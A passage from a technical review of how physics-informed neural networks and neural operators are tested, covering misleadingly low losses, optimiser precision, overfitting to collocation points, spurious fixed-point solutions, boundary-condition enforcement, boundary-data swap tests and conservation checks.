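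Is 0.013 a low loss? With equally weighted terms, an output of zero everywhere has a loss of 0.5, all of it from the initial condition. The successful runs of Xu and colleagues reached 0.000005. A user who has never seen a successful run has no such yardstick. (Some failures that the literature groups with this one are easier to spot. On their reaction and Allen–Cahn benchmarks, the failed PINNs stopped at losses of 0.20 and 0.47.)

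### Hard landscapes and imprecise arithmetic

Krishnapriyan and colleagues blamed the loss landscape, which is the loss as a function of the network's parameters. In their plots, the landscape around a trained network was smooth at $\beta=1$ and became more complex as $\beta$ grew, and they concluded that the optimiser was getting stuck. The network was large enough, because the same architecture found good solutions when trained differently. One method started training at a low $\beta$ and raised it gradually. Another, called time marching, trained the network on one short time interval after another. These methods cut the error by up to one or two orders of magnitude.

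Xu and colleagues dispute that the failed network is trapped. They tried 2,000 random starts, and all failed. They argue that if the right and wrong solutions lay in separate valleys of the loss, some starts should have landed in the right one. This is weak evidence, since the right valley could be very small. Their second experiment is more convincing. They took a network that had failed in single precision (FP32, about seven significant digits), switched to double precision (FP64, about sixteen), and continued training for 2,000 iterations. The loss fell slightly further without first rising, and the error dropped steeply.

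The early stop in training has been traced to L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates the curvature of the loss from its recent steps. A common implementation ends its inner loop when the changes fall below $10^{-7}$. Single precision cannot resolve relative changes smaller than about $1.2\times10^{-7}$, so the optimiser can stop while further progress is possible. In double precision, the same kind of PINN reached an error of 0.7% at $\beta=50$.

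A second constructed example helps to explain how so small a decrease in the loss can matter so much. Any function of $x-\beta t$ satisfies the convection equation exactly. Take

$$\hat u=A(x-50t)\,\sin(x-50t),$$

where $A(s)=1$ for $s\ge 0$ and $A$ falls in a straight line to 0 at $s=-30$. The wave now loses about a fifth of its original height each time it crosses the seam of the ring. The initial condition is exact, and the residual is zero apart from two harmless kinks. The only violation is the mismatch at the edges, which gives a loss of about 0.012 and a relative error of about 73%. Both numbers are close to the averages that Xu and colleagues report for their failed runs.

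Making $A$ fall more slowly lowers both the loss and the error, all the way to the exact solution. But the loss has to fall to about 0.000003 before the error drops to 1%. A loss of 0.013 is therefore far too high to guarantee an accurate solution in this problem, however densely one samples the loss, though this does not prove that the trained networks faded in this way.

One way to check for convergence is to rerun the training in double precision (FP64) with a stricter stopping tolerance. If the answer changes, the first run had not converged, but an unchanged answer may still be wrong. *Neither Precision Nor Architecture Alone* (2026) varied precision together with other remedies and found that FP64 lowered the average error in every controlled comparison, but fixed only one of five failures on hard convection problems. In another set of five runs, FP64 turned one failure into a success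 and one success into a failure, so the success rate stayed at three in five. Anyone making this check should therefore repeat it with several random seeds and look at each result.

### Overfitting to the collocation points

Andersen and Matsubara argue that the failed network has in fact finished training, on the wrong task. They trained a PINN at $\beta=50$ on 400 interior points and then measured the loss on a test set with 10,000 random interior points. The training loss fell smoothly to about 0.1 while the test loss stayed large. When they plotted the residual against time, it dipped at the collocation points and rose between them, much like the residual of the first constructed example. (They call 0.1 near the global minimum, which is generous when an output of zero scores 0.5.)

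If the network has memorised its points, standard remedies for overfitting should help, and they did. Andersen and Matsubara added a penalty on the gradient of each residual, so that the residual must be nearly flat at each collocation point as well as zero. With this penalty, the single-precision network learned the wave after a little over 5,000 iterations, and its training and test losses fell together. A penalty on the squared size of the network's weights also worked, but more slowly. Neither penalty guarantees a correct solution. In the first constructed example, $\varphi$ can be constant around every collocation time, which makes the gradient penalty zero too.

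Andersen and Matsubara tested the precision explanation on the wave equation, which describes a vibrating string. Xu and colleagues had solved it in double precision on a grid of $101\times101=10{,}201$ points. Andersen and Matsubara kept the double precision but reduced the grid to $12\times12=144$ points, and the PINN failed, again with dips in the residual at the collocation points. The same run with the gradient penalty succeeded. So double precision alone is not enough, and its earlier success depended partly on having many points.

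The corresponding check takes little compute and compares the residual on the training points with the residual on a large set of fresh points. In the first constructed example, each random point has a 1% chance of falling in the strip where the wave disappears. A set of 100 fresh points would miss the strip entirely in about 37% of tests, while a set of 10,000 would have about 100 points in it.

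It also helps to check where the residual is largest. Daw, Bu and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Propagation Failures in Physics-informed Neural Networks*, point out that the residual is low both where the network's solution is correct and where it is trivial. The residual is very high only in the narrow band between these regions, so the average can still be low.

Mukherjee and colleagues prove that if the average residual on randomly drawn points tends to zero, the true residual does too, provided that the networks stay within a compact set of functions. Roughly, this condition prevents the networks from developing ever steeper drops. Without it, a sequence of networks could keep narrowing the band faster than the tester adds points.

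### Spurious solutions and fresh points during training

Why not use fresh points throughout training? Wang, Koohy and colleagues (2026), in *When PINNs Go Wrong*, recommend this, but as half of a remedy. They argue that failure is more than an optimisation difficulty, because the sampled loss itself admits trivial and spurious solutions. The other half is pseudo-time stepping, a method from conventional fluid dynamics that *TSONN* (2023) adapted to neural solvers. Instead of asking the network to make the residual $R(\hat u)$ zero at once, each step asks it to satisfy

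$$\frac{\hat u^{(k+1)}-\hat u^{(k)}}{\delta\tau}+R\big(\hat u^{(k+1)}\big)=0,$$

where $\hat u^{(k)}$ is the network's output after the previous step and $\delta\tau$ is an artificial time step. When the output stops changing, the first term vanishes and the original equation remains. As *SPARK* (2026) explains, the extra term penalises large jumps early in training.

With fixed collocation points, a spurious solution can satisfy the stepping equation by staying the same. But if the points change between steps, some land where the residual is large, and the output has to change. Wang, Koohy and colleagues find that the main benefit of stepping, when combined with resampling, is that it reveals and avoids spurious solutions. The method depends heavily on the size of $\delta\tau$, and they find that the training loss is not a reliable guide for choosing it. They set it from an estimate of how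 the residual responds to small changes in the output.

One can test whether a finished network has memorised its training points by redrawing them and seeing whether the loss jumps. But a network can fail even if the points change throughout training. In *On the Role of Fixed Points of Dynamical Systems*, Rohrhofer, Posch and colleagues (2022) trained a network on the Allen–Cahn equation, redrawing 1,024 interior points at every epoch. Its solution was still wrong at later times after 50,000 epochs, though a second run agreed well with the reference solution after 200,000. Memorisation cannot explain the first result, because there was no fixed set of points to memorise.

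The wrong output resembled a function that is 0 in the middle of the domain and $-1$ on both sides. Both values satisfy the equation, so the function violates it only at the two jumps. A random point hits a jump with probability zero, so the sampled residual is zero for any finite number of fresh points. A real network can only approximate the jumps, which creates narrow bands of high residual, and the chance that a random point lands in one depends on the width of the bands.

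### Fixed points of the equation

The values 0 and $-1$ are fixed points of the Allen–Cahn equation, meaning that a system in either state stays there. Like the cold rod, a fixed point has zero residual everywhere, so denser sampling cannot reveal the error. Rohrhofer and colleagues note that every fixed point is therefore a global minimum of the physics part of the loss, and that only the initial and boundary conditions can rule it out.

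They tested this on a frictionless pendulum, training 100 networks for each setting. The pendulum should swing forever when released from 25 degrees. With a small tanh network, 98% of the runs succeeded over 2.5 seconds, but none did over 5 seconds. In every failed run, the predicted motion ended near the resting position at the bottom, as if there were friction. A larger network raised the success rate to 100% over 5 seconds and 49% over 7.5 seconds. Starting positions close to a fixed point were generally harder than those far from one.

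A wrong solution can even have a lower loss than the right one. Rohrhofer and colleagues showed this with the equation $y'=y(1-y^2)$, whose fixed points are 0, which is unstable, and $\pm1$, which are stable. They built the initial value into the network as a hard constraint. Suppose it is $y(0)=0.001$. The true solution moves away from 0 and is about 0.999 at time 10. An output that stays at 0.001 has a residual of only 0.001 throughout, so its mean squared residual is one millionth, on any set of points, and it is wrong by almost 1 at the end. (The instability of the fixed point amplifies the small residual, as in the error bounds above.)

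In the experiment, ten labelled points guided some networks to the true solution, and training then continued on the physics loss alone. For starting values close enough to 0, unguided networks that stayed near the fixed point reached a lower physics loss than the guided ones. A better optimiser would not help here, because the incorrect networks already have the lower loss.

A PINN can also reach a low loss with the wrong solution for fluid flow past a cylinder. Above a Reynolds number (the ratio of inertial to viscous forces) of about 48, the steady symmetric flow becomes unstable, and vortices leave the two sides of the cylinder alternately. Rohrhofer and colleagues gave a PINN reference data for the first half of a shedding period at Reynolds number 100 and used it to predict the flow after that. Its prediction drifted to a steady flow, yet its lowest physics loss was 0.000083, compared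 with 0.00021 for a network that was trained on data for the whole interval and reproduced the vortices.

So a tester should list the trivial solutions before training, put each into the loss, and compare its loss and output with those of the trained network. For $y(0)=0.001$, this would show that a trivial solution can reach a loss of one millionth, so a loss that low is not evidence that the network is right. The check misses fixed points that nobody has thought of. It can also raise false alarms, since many physical systems, such as the cooling rod, do settle into a steady state.

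Sometimes the unwanted solution satisfies the same equations and boundary conditions as the correct one. *Solution multiplicity and effects of data and eddy viscosity on Navier-Stokes solutions* describes PINNs for flow in a box with a moving lid. Some agreed with direct numerical simulation, but others converged to an unstable solution that cannot occur physically. No residual test can reject such a solution, so the tester has to check whether the flow would persist after a small disturbance.

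*Regularizing PINNs against Unstable Fixed Points* (2026) adds a penalty for unstable fixed points when training on ordinary differential equations. The penalty is based on how small disturbances of the candidate solution would grow. On the van der Pol oscillator with 20 random starting states, every PINN trained without the penalty converged to the unstable fixed point, while training with it succeeded. The penalty targets only unstable states, so it probably would not prevent a network from wrongly predicting that a frictionless pendulum comes to rest at the bottom.

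### Where the explanations conflict

Xu and colleagues think training of the failed network at $\beta=50$ stopped too early, whereas Andersen and Matsubara think the network successfully minimised a loss that covered too few points. The failures look the same, but the experiments differed. Xu and colleagues used 101 grid times, or about 13 per period of the wave. Andersen and Matsubara used 400 points, which would give fewer than three grid times per period if the points formed a square grid.

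Andersen and Matsubara also used a looser stopping rule in single precision. They ended those runs when the loss improved by less than about 0.03% over 100 iterations, a threshold more than 20,000 times as large as the one they used in double precision. The gap between their training and test loss is good evidence of overfitting on 400 points, but it doesn't establish that overfitting caused the failure on 10,201 points. The fading wave satisfies the equation exactly in the interior and is still wrong, so that failure could have had another cause.

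The groups mostly agree about the Allen–Cahn equation. Andersen and Matsubara found that the training and test losses stalled together in single precision, so they classify this as an optimisation problem rather than overfitting. Double precision fixed it, consistent with the findings of Xu and colleagues, and Rohrhofer and colleagues overcame it by training longer. In the double-precision run, the test loss began to rise again late in training, which suggests that overfitting can follow once the optimisation problem is solved.

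Several of these causes can act in one run. Zero is a steady solution of the convection equation, so a network can follow the wave at first and output zero later, with a nonzero residual only at the transition. Sparse collocation points can miss the transition. Even with dense points, it adds little to the loss, and imprecise arithmetic can stop the optimiser before the transition is removed. *A unified scalable framework for causal sweeping strategies for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2023) gives an example with a time span five times longer. The PINN converged to zero, and its residual at later times was exactly zero, so the loss there did not move the network towards the correct wave.

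Time marching helps under most of these explanations. Rohrhofer and colleagues found that the false minimum gradually disappeared as they shortened the time span. For the Allen–Cahn equation, they had to shorten it to about a hundredth of its original length.

### Do the remedies work together?

Shah (2026), in *Complementary, Not Cumulative*, tested remedies alone and in combination on a standard cylinder flow at Reynolds number 100. The same PINN had solved the steady flow at Reynolds number 20 with errors below 3%. At 100, it wrongly predicted a nearly steady flow, and no single remedy fixed this. Shah then added 1% of the reference data to the training of every configuration, so the comparison below does not test whether the PINN can solve the equations from physics alone.

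Among the remedies, Fourier features and sine activations help a network represent rapid oscillations. Causal weighting gives early times more weight in training, and adaptive weights change the balance between the loss terms as training proceeds. The Strouhal number is the dimensionless shedding frequency, and its true value here is 0.300.

| Remedies added | Error in cross-stream velocity | Predicted Strouhal number |
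|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 0.013 |
| Fourier features | 70.5% | 0.025 |
| Causal weighting | 70.5% | 0.013 |
| Sine activations | 70.5% | 0.025 |
| Hard boundary condition on the cylinder | 72.4% | 0.025 |
| Adaptive weights | 89.8% | 0.013 |
| Fourier features + causal weighting | 38.4% | 0.300 |
| Sine activations + causal weighting | 17.1% | 0.300 |
| Sine activations + causal weighting + adaptive weights | 75.7% | 0.088 |
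| Sine activations + causal weighting + Fourier features | 99.8% | 0.025 |

Two remedies that did not help separately worked well together, but adding a third made the result much worse. The best pair reached an error of 4.8% with a larger network and longer training. Fine-tuning that network with L-BFGS, a common last step in PINN training, then raised the error to 80.3%.

The last row of the table also shows a low physics loss with a useless output. Fourier features and sine activations both raise the frequencies in the first layer, and their effects multiply. This made the physics loss 79 times larger at the start of training. The network reduced it by shrinking its output to a nearly constant field, whose derivatives are all close to zero. By epoch 15, the physics loss had settled at about 0.000004. The data and boundary terms did not vanish, so a tester who looks at each term separately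 is more likely to notice the failure.

Remedies that address different problems often combine well, but not always. Causal weighting works well with sine activations, and Andersen and Matsubara combined double precision with the gradient penalty to reduce the error at $\beta=50$ to 0.0005% using 800 points in total. Adaptive weights also address a separate problem, but adding them to a pair of remedies that worked made the combination fail. Shah gives one result per configuration and used too little training for most of them to converge. Results can also vary widely between seeds, so the exact ranking may not be reliable. The large collapses are more trustworthy because Shah traced them to specific changes in the weights.

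Shah concluded that some reference data is necessary to learn vortex shedding. In *Data-free continuous-time physics-informed neural networks for vortex shedding*, Delcey, Regan and colleagues (2026) have since trained a network to do so without any, though in a somewhat different domain. They started from an asymmetric flow and trained over successive time windows, each about 7% of a shedding period. The shedding frequency and average drag were within 0.5% of a conventional solver's values.

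Those averages hid jumps in the pressure at every junction between windows, which arose because each new window took over the velocity from the previous one but not the pressure. These jumps accounted for 53% of the total variation in the lift force. To fix this, Delcey and colleagues had to pass on the pressure as well and penalise any change over time in the divergence of the velocity, which must stay at zero in an incompressible fluid. Together, these changes made the jumps in lift about 20 times smaller. Without the penalty, passing on the pressure removed most of the jump in lift but left sharp kinks in the pressure at the junctions. The penalty alone only reduced the jumps.

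## How are boundary and initial conditions tested?

Suppose a thin square plate with no internal heat source has settled to a steady temperature $u$. It then obeys Laplace's equation,

$$\frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial x^2}+\frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial y^2}=0,$$

and the temperatures along its four edges determine the temperature everywhere inside. Now suppose a network outputs $\hat u=u+5$, which is five degrees too hot at every point. The derivatives of a constant are zero, so the residual is zero everywhere, and even the heat flow is correct. The only way to find this error without a reference solution is to compare the output with the prescribed edge temperatures.

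The shape of a boundary error matters as well as its size. On a circular plate, the error at the centre equals the average error around the rim, so a constant error reaches the centre undiminished, while errors of opposite sign cancel. Sukumar and Roy (2026), in *A Wachspress-based transfinite formulation for exactly enforcing Dirichlet boundary conditions*, solved Laplace's equation on a unit square with edge values that oscillate five times along each side between $-1$ and 1. The solution shrank to about 0.04 at a distance of 0.1 from the edges. A boundary error of that shape would fade just as fast, because the error obeys the same equation. It therefore helps to report the average signed error along the boundary as well as the root-mean-square and largest errors, which don't distinguish these cases.

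### What to measure

The right measurement depends on the type of condition, but every test should use many points that were not in the training set.

- For a prescribed value, compare $\hat u$ with that value along the edge. Dividing by the range of the solution makes results from different problems comparable.
- For a prescribed flux, compare the slope of $\hat u$ perpendicular to the edge with the prescribed slope. Checking values is not enough, since the ripple $0.001\sin(1000\pi x)$ from the rod example leaves the end temperatures exact but changes the slope there by about 3. If every edge of a steady problem has a flux condition, a constant error violates none of them, and the tester needs one more fact, such as the average temperature.
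- For a periodic condition, compare the two matching edges with each other. The heat equation requires their slopes to match as well as their values, because a kink at the seam acts like a hidden heat source. Small mismatches can matter a great deal, as the fading wave in the convection example showed.
- For an outflow condition, first compare the output with whatever the modeller imposed where fluid leaves the domain, often a zero slope in the outward direction. This condition is itself an approximation. To see whether it does any harm, move the outlet further downstream and check whether the flow upstream changes, or send a pulse through the outlet and measure how much of it reflects.
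- For an initial condition, compare the whole starting profile. The wave equation also needs a starting velocity, so there the time derivative at $t=0$ has to match too.

Initial and boundary conditions can contradict each other where they meet. Yadav, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Validation of a Physics-Guided Machine Learning Extrapolation Framework*, study a rod at 20 °C whose right end jumps to 80 °C at time zero. If a model's output is continuous and equals 80 °C at that end at $t=0$, it must be wrong by almost 60 degrees somewhere nearby. The largest initial error is therefore useless as a score here, but the root-mean-square error can still be small.

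### Errors that sampling can hide

*Adaptive Hard-Soft Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Robust Boundary-Constrained PDE Solving* points out that a penalty enforces a condition only on average. A mean squared boundary error of 0.0001 could mean an error of 0.01 everywhere, or an error of 0.1 along 1% of the edge and none elsewhere. A small set of random test points could easily miss that 1%, just as it could miss the strip where the convection wave disappeared. Such errors are likely at corners because two conditions meet there, so it makes sense to place extra test points near them.

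Walls cause a similar problem in fluid flow. A viscous fluid has zero velocity at a solid wall (the no-slip condition) and reaches its full speed across a thin layer next to the wall. If this layer fills 1% of the domain, and the predicted velocity is wrong by half the full speed inside it and correct elsewhere, the root-mean-square error over the whole domain is only 5% of the full speed. But the friction on the wall depends on the slope of the velocity in this layer, so it could be badly wrong.

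*Mixed data-source transfer learning for a turbulence model augmented physics-informed neural network* (2026) reports that, for flow around an aircraft wing section, a PINN with a penalised no-slip condition put the stagnation point, where the oncoming flow comes to rest, upstream of the wing's front edge. Enforcing the condition more strictly reduced the false velocity along most of the surface by up to a factor of 100 and improved the predicted pressure.

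### How to make boundary values exact

The hard constraint for the rod multiplied the network by $x(1-x)$, which is zero at both ends. Sukumar and Srivastava (2021), in *Exact imposition of boundary conditions with distance functions*, brought a more general recipe to PINNs, which works as follows:

1. For each piece $i$ of the boundary, choose a smooth function $\phi_i$ that is zero on that piece, positive elsewhere, and rises with slope 1 as one moves straight inward. This is an approximate distance to the piece.
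2. Combine these functions into $\phi=\big(\sum_i 1/\phi_i\big)^{-1}$, which is zero on the whole boundary.
3. Blend the prescribed values $g_i$ using the weights $w_i=\phi/\phi_i$. On piece $i$, the weight $w_i$ is 1 and the others are 0.

The output is then

$$\hat u=\sum_i w_i\,g_i+\phi\,N_\theta ,$$

where $N_\theta$ is the network. For a rod of length 1, the two distances are $x$ and $1-x$. They give $\phi=x(1-x)$ and the weights $1-x$ and $x$, so the recipe reproduces the formula from Lagaris and colleagues.

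A straight edge of finite length takes more work, because the distance to the infinite line through it is also zero beyond its ends. Deguchi and Asai (2025), in *Reliable and efficient inverse analysis using physics-informed neural networks with distance functions*, use

$$\phi_i=\sqrt{s^2+\left(\frac{\sqrt{s^4+t^2}-t}{2}\right)^2},$$

where $s$ measures distance from the infinite line and $t$ is positive inside the circle that has the edge as its diameter and negative outside it. On the edge itself, $s=0$ and $t\ge 0$, so $\phi_i=0$. Further along the same line $t$ is negative and $\phi_i=|t|$.

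The same functions can make a flux exact. If $h$ is the prescribed slope in the inward direction $\nu$, then

$$\hat u=N_\theta-\phi\left(\frac{\partial N_\theta}{\partial\nu}-h\right)$$

has slope $h$ at the boundary, because $\phi$ is zero there and rises with slope 1. Deguchi and Asai note that simply multiplying all the distances together gives a function with the wrong slope, so it cannot be used this way.

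When this recipe is applied to Laplace's equation, a few collocation points near the corners can dominate the loss. Near a corner between two perpendicular edges, $\phi$ is approximately $xy/(x+y)$, and the sum of its second derivatives at the point $(d,d)$ is $-1/(2d)$. The residual contains this sum multiplied by the network's output, and the sum's magnitude grows from 50 at $d=0.01$ to 5,000 at $d=0.0001$.

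Sukumar and Roy demonstrated the effect on a plate with temperatures between 0 and 1, using a grid of 100 collocation points. With the outermost points 0.01 from the edges, the largest error was about 0.001. When they moved these points to within 0.0001 of the edges, the error rose to about 0.1. The boundary values were exact both times, so a boundary test could not have detected the difference.

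They avoid the problem by correcting the network's own boundary values. For the rod, this means

$$\hat u=(1-x)h_0+x\,h_1+N_\theta(x)-(1-x)N_\theta(0)-x\,N_\theta(1),$$

where $h_0$ and $h_1$ are the prescribed end temperatures. They extend this to convex polygons with smooth blending functions, and the largest error stayed around 0.000001 for both point placements. *Enforcing boundary conditions for physics-informed neural operators* (2025) reports the same corner instability in neural operators and relaxes the requirements on the distance function to remove it.

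As noted earlier, built-in boundary values are exact whatever the network does in the interior. Yadav and colleagues built the end temperatures of their heated rod into a PINN and gave it the exact solution for a limited range of times. On a temperature scale from 0 to 1, its mean error was 0.00099 at a time 10% before that range began and 0.00717 at a time 25% before. At both times the boundary error was zero. (The series they print for the exact solution has coefficients that belong to a different starting temperature. It also has the correct end temperatures, so a boundary test would not catch this mistake either.)

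### Are built-in conditions more accurate?

Building the conditions into the model removes the boundary term from the loss, so there is no need to choose a weight for it. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models* shows the effect of a bad weight on a one-dimensional problem with fixed end values. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes a failure in which the optimiser fits the boundary conditions but not the equation in the interior.

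However, the measured comparisons disagree. Deguchi and Asai solved Poisson's equation on a square with values prescribed on three edges and flux on the fourth. In *Exact Boundary Enforcement Along Implicit Geometries for Physics-Informed, Deep Learning Problems*, Rucker and Erickson (2026) simulated waves in an elastic solid and measured error against a manufactured solution. The table gives relative errors averaged over five runs in the first study and ten in the second.

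| Problem | Source | All conditions penalised | All conditions built in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, zero flux on one edge | Deguchi and Asai | 2.45% | 0.26% |
| Poisson, nonzero flux on one edge | Deguchi and Asai | 2.76% | 0.33% |
| Elastic waves, displacements prescribed | Rucker and Erickson | 0.57% | 0.14% |
| Elastic waves, displacements and surface forces | Rucker and Erickson | 0.20% | 5.12% |
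| Elastic waves in first-order form, velocities | Rucker and Erickson | 0.05% | 0.15% |
| Elastic waves in first-order form, velocities and surface forces | Rucker and Erickson | 0.04% | 0.19% |

Penalties outperformed built-in conditions in three of the four elastic-wave comparisons. The largest gap may have arisen because building in a surface force puts a derivative of the network in the output formula, which the equation then differentiates twice more. The first-order form avoids this by treating stress as a separate output, but penalties still did better there. Rucker and Erickson suspect that the distance functions distort the solution in the interior. Built-in conditions did have one clear advantage in the first-order tests, where they cut the running time by almost half.

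The two groups also trained differently. Deguchi and Asai used Adam, a standard gradient method, and their penalised runs soon stopped improving. Rucker and Erickson used L-BFGS, which may cope better with competing loss terms. Both groups kept the weight of the boundary penalty fixed at 1. *A Systematic Analysis of Automatic Differentiation versus Discretization-based Constraints* (2026) also found larger errors with penalties under identical settings, but cautions that its penalised runs do not show the best penalties can achieve. Neither approach is therefore better in general, and it is worth trying both if resources allow.

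Whether a condition is built into the model or enforced with a penalty sometimes depends on how hard it is to build in. *Adaptive Domain Decomposition for Finite Basis Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) divides the domain among several networks. It builds in prescribed values but uses penalties for periodic conditions, because those are harder to build into this method.

### Swapping the boundary data of a neural operator

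A neural operator can match the boundary values in every test case and still respond wrongly to new boundary values. The swap test checks for this by changing only the boundary data while keeping the equation and source term the same. It does not apply to an ordinary PINN, which has no boundary input to change.

Shikhman (2026), in *One Operator to Rule Them All?*, ran the test on Poisson's equation on a $64\times64$ grid, with values prescribed on the left and bottom edges and fluxes on the right and top. The boundary data were random smooth curves from one of two distributions. In distribution A, both values and fluxes averaged zero. In distribution B, values averaged 0.6 and fluxes 0.2, and the fluxes also varied more. Shikhman trained one Fourier neural operator on each distribution and a third on A without boundary inputs, each for 2,500 steps on batches of 12 examples. The table gives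 relative errors.

| Training data | Tested on A | Tested on B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.078 | 0.489 |
| B | 0.601 | 0.102 |
| A, no boundary inputs | 0.999 | 1.001 |

On the same test data, the operator trained on the other distribution had an error five to eight times as large. Shikhman also shifted the prescribed values by up to 1 in either direction, and the error grew smoothly with the size of the shift. The error also grew when the boundary curves contained higher frequencies than those in training.

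The failure under a shift is striking because the correct response is simple. If all the prescribed values rise by 0.6 and nothing else changes, the exact solution rises by 0.6 everywhere, as in the plate example. A user could build in this behavior by subtracting the average prescribed value before running the network and adding it back to the output.

Shikhman argues that such failures follow from the training objective, which penalises errors only for boundary conditions in the training distribution. An operator that matches the true solution operator for those boundary conditions but differs for others has the same training loss, so even unlimited data from the same distribution and a perfect optimiser would not make training favour the true operator.

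This argument shows only that failure is possible, and it applies to unfamiliar forcings and every other kind of shift. A network's behavior outside its training distribution depends on its architecture. For example, Poisson's equation is linear, so a strictly linear model could learn the correct response to all boundary data on the grid from enough independent examples. A Fourier neural operator is nonlinear and has no such guarantee.

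The experiment used one equation, one architecture and one random seed. Shikhman's standard deviations measure variation between test batches, not between training runs. A different seed would probably not remove a gap this large, but the difference between 0.489 and 0.601 may be due to the choice of seed.

### Did the reference solver converge?

The reference solution is a more serious concern. Shikhman computed it with Jacobi iteration, which repeatedly replaces each grid value with the average of its four neighbours plus a contribution from the forcing. The training data used 220 sweeps over the grid and the test data used 320, which are both very few for this grid. Smooth errors shrink slowest, and the slowest would still be at about 93% of its original size after 220 sweeps and 91% after 320.

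Shikhman does not state the starting guess. If it was zero, the computed solutions were far from satisfying Poisson's equation. The effect of a constant edge value would have fallen to a sixth of that value about 15 grid cells from the edge after 220 sweeps, and about 18 cells from the edge after 320. The fields would look more like the temperatures in a plate shortly after its edges were heated than those in a steady state.

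The different sweep counts could also have inflated the errors on familiar boundary data. When one edge is held at a constant value, the fields after 220 and 320 sweeps differ by about 14% far from any corner. The difference is smaller when the edge values vary rapidly, because the field then settles faster. So part of the 0.078 and 0.102 errors may come from the solver rather than the network.

The swap result is much harder to explain this way, because both operators were tested on the same fields and one did far better. The qualitative finding therefore probably holds, but the exact numbers may not carry over to a properly solved Poisson problem.

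The result without boundary inputs is more doubtful. Because the boundary data in A average zero, such a network can at best predict the solution for the forcing alone. Shikhman confirmed for one forcing that the network's output closely matched the average over many boundary conditions. An output of zero would give almost the same error as the network's 0.999, so the forcing must have contributed very little to the test fields. Stopping the solver early could be one reason, since the effect of the forcing also builds up over the sweeps. Repeating the study with a converged solver would take little compute, as the grid has only 4,096 points.

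### Operators designed for varied boundary conditions

Mousavi, Mishra and De Lorenzis (2026), in *Imposing Boundary Conditions on Neural Operators via Learned Function Extensions*, try to improve how boundary data enter the network. Most neural operators take inputs defined throughout the domain, but boundary data exist only at its edge. The simplest solution is to fill the interior with zeros and add a mask that marks the boundary. Mousavi and colleagues instead train an additional module that uses attention to spread the boundary data across the domain, so that each interior location can draw on all the boundary points.

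The tests used 18 datasets with widely varying boundary conditions, which had up to eight segments of random size, position and type. On the nine datasets for elastic materials, the learned module reduced the average error of one operator, RIGNO, from 30.6% with zero-filling to 11.0%. It reduced the error of a second operator, GAOT, by only 1.4 percentage points, or 13% in relative terms. Very large versions of RIGNO also did well with zero-filling, so the module partly makes up for a small network.

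These gains are on test cases that resemble the training data. Mousavi and colleagues took a module trained on prescribed values and trained it further on 512 examples of a problem that also included flux conditions. Its final error was 4.7% lower than when training started from scratch, which shows that some of what the module had learned was reusable. This is not a swap test, because the network saw the new conditions before the test.

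Mousavi and colleagues also added noise to the boundary inputs of Poisson problems. Errors stayed below 7% when the noise was about a third as large as the signal. A correct solver should behave roughly this way, because rapid variations along the boundary fade quickly towards the interior. They describe an earlier method, BOON, which enforces boundary conditions exactly in a neural operator but only marginally improved accuracy over the whole domain.

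*Generalized Neural Operator for Parametric and Boundary-Value Problems* (Li, Sun and Wang, 2026) comes closer to a swap test. Its network converts prescribed values, fluxes and periodic conditions into a common internal form, so the rest of the network handles only one type. On a mixture of all three types, its normalised squared error was 0.078 for the heat equation and 0.056 for advection, compared with 0.092 and 0.072 for the best competing models.

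They then trained on advection problems with boundary values and fluxes between $-10$ and 10, and tested on magnitudes between 10 and 15. They also changed the range of flow speeds. The error rose only from 0.080 to 0.083, while the best competitor in the shifted test had an error of 0.278. These errors are squared, so 0.083 corresponds to a typical error of about 29% of the solution's standard deviation and is not comparable with Shikhman's 0.078.

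This shift was also milder than Shikhman's. One competing model received no boundary data and had to infer the conditions from five initial snapshots, yet its error rose only from 0.251 to 0.278. In an advection problem, boundary data travel inward at the speed of the flow and may affect only part of the domain during a short rollout. Li, Sun and Wang's result is encouraging, but a steady problem would be a harder test because every interior value would depend on the entire boundary.

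## How are conservation laws and other physical properties tested?

A tank contains 100 units of dissolved salt. Water carries 2 units of salt per second in and 1.5 out. After 10 seconds the tank must contain $100+20-15=105$ units, no matter how the salt has spread inside it. If a neural solver's output adds up to 103, the solver has lost 2 units, and we can tell this without a reference solution.

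The same bookkeeping works for any equation of the form

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}+\nabla\cdot F=S,$$

where $u$ is the amount per unit volume, $F$ is its flow and $S$ is the source. Integrate this over a region $\Omega$ and a time $T$. The divergence theorem turns the middle term into flow through the surface $\partial\Omega$, so

$$\int_\Omega u(T)\,dx=\int_\Omega u(0)\,dx-\int_0^T\!\!\oint_{\partial\Omega}F\cdot n\,dS\,dt+\int_0^T\!\!\int_\Omega S\,dx\,dt,$$

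where $n$ points outward. The content now equals the content before, plus inflow, minus outflow, plus sources. In a sealed region without sources, the content must stay constant.

The relative error depends on what we divide the discrepancy by. The missing 2 units are only 1.9% of the 105 in the tank, but they are 40% of the net gain of 5. Dividing by the total also gives misleading percentages when positive and negative values nearly cancel.

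Computing the balance twice, once with the prescribed flows and once with the flows implied by the network's output, also helps locate the error. Suppose the output implies an outflow of 1.7 units per second. Then $100+20-17=103$, so the output is self-consistent and the error is at the outlet. If the implied outflow is the correct 1.5, the error is a loss of salt inside the tank.

### Balances in every cell

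A global balance can hold even if 2 units have jumped from one end of the tank to the other. To catch this, divide the tank into cells and check each one. Singha (2025), in *Learning Under Laws*, does this with the standard finite-volume balance. In one dimension, the unexplained change in the content of cell $i$ during one time step is

$$B_i=h\,\big(c_i^{\text{after}}-c_i^{\text{before}}\big)-\tau\,\big(F_i^{\text{left}}-F_i^{\text{right}}\big)-\tau h\,S_i .$$

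Here $h$ is the cell width, $\tau$ is the length of the time step, $c_i$ is the average of $u$ in the cell, and $S_i$ is the average source. The two $F_i$ are the rightward flows through the cell's left and right faces. (Singha divides the result by $h\tau$.) When we add up the cells, every interior flow cancels, because what leaves one cell enters the next. So if every cell balances, the whole region does too. The local test needs the flows during each time step, which makes it hard to apply to a network that outputs only widely spaced snapshots.

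The local balance is simpler for an incompressible fluid because the volume of fluid in a cell cannot change, so the net outflow must be zero at every instant. The divergence $\partial v_x/\partial x+\partial v_y/\partial y$ of the velocity $(v_x,v_y)$ must therefore be zero everywhere, which we can check on a single snapshot.

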